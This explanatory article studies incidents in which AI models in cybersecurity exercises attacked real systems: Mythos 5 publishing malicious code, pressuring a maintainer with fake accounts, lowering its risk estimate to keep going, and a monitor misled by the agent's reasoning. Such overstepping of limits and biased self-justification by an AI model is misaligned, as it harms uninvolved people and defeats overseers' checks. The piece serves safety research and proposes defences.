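Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate details. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of re-runs with this evidence, up from about 11% without it. It took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of re-runs with or without the new evidence. In one of them, it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

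A single explicit statement worked much better. When the record stated that a connection led to a live host on the public internet, not an imitation, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of re-runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

Mythos 5 may have cared whether its victims were real, even though the 45% did not change. The blunt line is evidence that it did, and the earlier result has another possible explanation. A statement that the target "might" be real can express anything from a passing doubt to near certainty. If the model carried on whenever it thought a simulation was more likely than not, extra clues could make it hedge more without making it stop. Its answers to follow-up questions fit this explanation. After seeing the added evidence, it acknowledged a possible effect on real people or systems in only 17% of cases, compared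 with 10% without it, and even that difference may be chance. If this explanation is right, the model was still reckless, because it had a doubt and gave it too little weight.

The model's own recent activity also affected whether it stopped. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

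The research model was more sensitive to statements about whether the environment was real, at least when they appeared in its own reasoning. When the researchers re-ran it from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped again within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs. It always stopped if they started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never did if they started it with a statement that the environment was simulated. With a neutral opening, it stopped in 14% of runs.

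Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so more evidence of this had no effect. Evidence about permission did:

| Change to the record | Any action on the real site | Altering data, bypassing controls or scanning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| Banner on the site forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

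When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted it, and whether it covered a real company's system, the model answered every time that it had no permission. It evidently had the information to answer correctly, but it raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of re-runs.

### Looking for a hidden belief

A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to its internal state if it writes "this is simulated" while its activations encode doubt. Researchers have used linear probes to look for evaluation awareness, but here Anthropic mainly used two tools that translate activations into words.

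The template lens, or T-lens, uses averages, as Cohen and colleagues' method for lookalikes does. Researchers take a word, such as "perhaps", and average the activations that come just before it across a large body of text. They then measure how strongly an activation from the run resembles that average. In sentences where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, words for uncertainty scored slightly high at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Those sentences contained no hedging words.

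A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains an activation in a paragraph of ordinary language. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the NLA's explanation indicated that something was real. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the explanation mentioned a real payment page.

Such explanations are hard to interpret, partly because NLAs can produce false details. The word "real" is also ambiguous. An activation may encode that a page looks exactly like the genuine one, and the NLA may describe this as "a real payment page", much as people call a drawing of a dog "a dog". A useful control would be to apply the NLA to an exercise that is actually simulated and count how often "real" appears.

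The researchers also looked for signs that the models were making excuses. Among 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated, 103 (4%) consistently produced explanations such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so these explanations may only describe the text. The research model provides a better comparison. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers where it said it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on, and the researchers found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

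Anthropic calls all of this weak evidence and found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The copies' judgements are better evidence that the model could extract the relevant information, but they don't show that it did so during the run.

### From honest mistake to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that what they encountered was simulated. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and recklessness. The September assessment confirmed that view, using the term "biased reasoning", and Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude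 said. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gave the simpler explanation that the environment had accidentally given the model false information and the model had believed it.

The July reading is reasonable for the start of each run, when the models had little to go on except false instructions. It doesn't explain why copies of Mythos 5 interpreted the same evidence so differently, and it doesn't fit Opus 4.7, whose false belief was about permission, not reality. It also included the hopeful observation that the research model, the newest, had stopped by itself, but the 5.5% figure suggests that this was lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten turns, it would still have had about an even chance of continuing after 120 turns. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely.

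An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allows a further check because the internet access there was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of these, according to AISI (2026), it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, but caused no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers didn't know at first how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

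*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then studied simulated versions of that evaluation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. That is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake, although a direct question may prompt a thought that the model wouldn't otherwise have had. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but less strikingly.

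Anthropic ran its own simulated exercise, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The latter two, both newer models, did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

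All these models were right that they were in a simulation, which makes the results hard to judge. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. This seems sensible for Mythos 5 at least, since it gave the same excuse on the real internet. The improvement in newer models is less certain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether it comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

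Training may also partly explain why the models so readily called things simulated. Many of their training tasks use mock websites and applications, where that conclusion is correct, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards it when unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour, such as paying with a colleague's card, on the grounds that nothing was real. This became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. But a model that rarely uses the real internet in training has little chance to learn how it differs from an imitation.

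METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It doesn't seem to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of a different document, based on that document alone.

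### Acting on a 95% belief

In the Mythos 5 record, Anthropic asked the model how likely it was that its target was a real outside system, and it answered 5%. It had also said that it wouldn't take its next step against a real target, so the researchers asked why it was going ahead. The model called its 5% a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less.

Suppose that 5% was the right figure. Let *p* be the probability that the target is real, *H* the cost of attacking a real target, and *C* the cost of abandoning an exercise that turns out to be simulated. Continuing has an expected cost of *pH*, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Continuing is the better choice only if

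*H* / *C* < (1 − *p*) / *p*.

With *p* at 0.05, the right-hand side is 19. Being 95% sure that nothing is real therefore justifies continuing only if a real attack would cost less than 19 times as much as a wasted exercise. With invented costs of $1,000 for a wasted exercise, $100,000 for a real attack and $50 for asking someone who knows the answer, the choice looks like this:

| Choice | Cost if simulated (95%) | Cost if real (5%) | Expected cost |
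|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | $0 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Stop | $1,000 | $0 | $950 |
| Ask, then decide | $50 | $50, plus nothing further | $50 |

At these prices, continuing would make sense only if the chance of a real target were below about 1%. Even at exactly 1%, continuing would cost $1,000 on average and stopping $990. (Asking is cheapest by far, as long as the answer is reliable.)

The two errors also differ in ways the table doesn't show. A developer can repeat an abandoned exercise, but a leak of private data may be impossible to undo. Stopping sets back the developer, while continuing harms people who never agreed to take part. Small risks also add up, so a developer that ran 1,000 exercises, each with a 5% risk of attacking a real target, should expect about 50 such attacks. The attacks may also come in clusters, since all four Opus 4.7 runs mistook the same company for the fictional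 one.

The inequality is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, and Mythos 5 lowered its estimate without new evidence. An agent that can revise *p* whenever it would otherwise have to stop can always satisfy the inequality. The estimate, or at least some limit on what the agent may do with it, has to come from outside the agent.

### Scope and outside checks

One remedy is to make a model's behavior depend less on whether it can tell a real system from a simulated one. Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked outside testers to state which targets and actions are in scope, and to phrase limits as instructions instead of claims. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the internet turns out to be available, whereas the claim "You do not have internet access" would then be false and set no limit. The false claim also gives the model a reason to think that whatever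 it reaches must be fake.

An instruction at the top of a long task may not be enough, because the reminder to Mythos 5 quickly lost its effect. Developers could repeat the instruction, or enforce the same limits outside the model by blocking connections that aren't on an approved list. Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents that can't reach their target tend to look for another one. Giving agents a way to quit also helps. When researchers offered the research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it used the command in every re-run within four turns of losing its target.

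Checks on whether an environment is real should not depend on the agent's reasoning. The research model ran its own tests of whether the internet was real and usually got the wrong answer. A separate monitor can also be misled if it reads the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic tried one on the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning convinced it that nothing was real. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The blunt line in the resampling experiment suggests another kind of check, in which the network software labels each connection as internal or public so that the agent doesn't have to infer this from certificates and dates.

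In practice, this resembles adding a depth sensor to a robot that would otherwise grasp at a picture on a screen, but no study appears to have shown that the agents' failures and the visual ones share a mechanism. The agents also made the opposite error, treating real systems as imitations, whereas the robot treated a depiction as a real object.

The agent could also choose only actions that would be acceptable whether or not the target is real. Five times, Mythos 5 noted that its next step would work on either a real or a simulated internet and continued without asking whether the step would be permissible on both. None of these five steps was itself harmful. Searching the documents inside the exercise is permissible in either case, but publishing malicious software on what may be the real PyPI is not. This rule would also have required Opus 4.7 to stop, although it was already right about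 what was real.

### The cost of caution

Treating every exercise as real also causes problems. Developers run cybersecurity tests to find out what a model can do, and they deliberately make the targets realistic. A model that held back whenever a target looked real would appear less capable than it is, and its developer might release it with too few safeguards. It would also be less useful to people who defend computer systems and need to practise attacks.

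Anthropic faced a version of this trade-off while training Mythos 5. Some early training tasks were impossible for a legitimate reason, and Anthropic rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Weak signs suggested that these tasks made the model lazy. Employees found a version trained without them, and with a penalty for unnecessary questions, much more usable, so that version became Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake and no longer thinks they were a particular cause of the laziness. In a later comparison of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with lower being better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 and a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8.

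An agent can be cautious without refusing a task. Professional security testers attack real systems with their owners' written permission, and an agent with a clear list of targets can do the same without knowing whether they are simulated. Cases without such a list are harder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder incidents on live websites, including some run by US government agencies, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form it shouldn't have or worked around a restriction to reach data. According to a Korean-language summary on the forum PyTorchKR (2026), these happened during tasks unrelated to hacking, such as web searches and form-filling. Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of them, but notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

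An agent that asked before every click would be of little use for such work. The same inequality suggests when it should ask. It can run a search even if it only weakly believes that the website is a mock-up, because the search would do little harm on a real one. It should ask before submitting a sensitive form in someone's name, even if it is nearly certain that the website is a mock-up.
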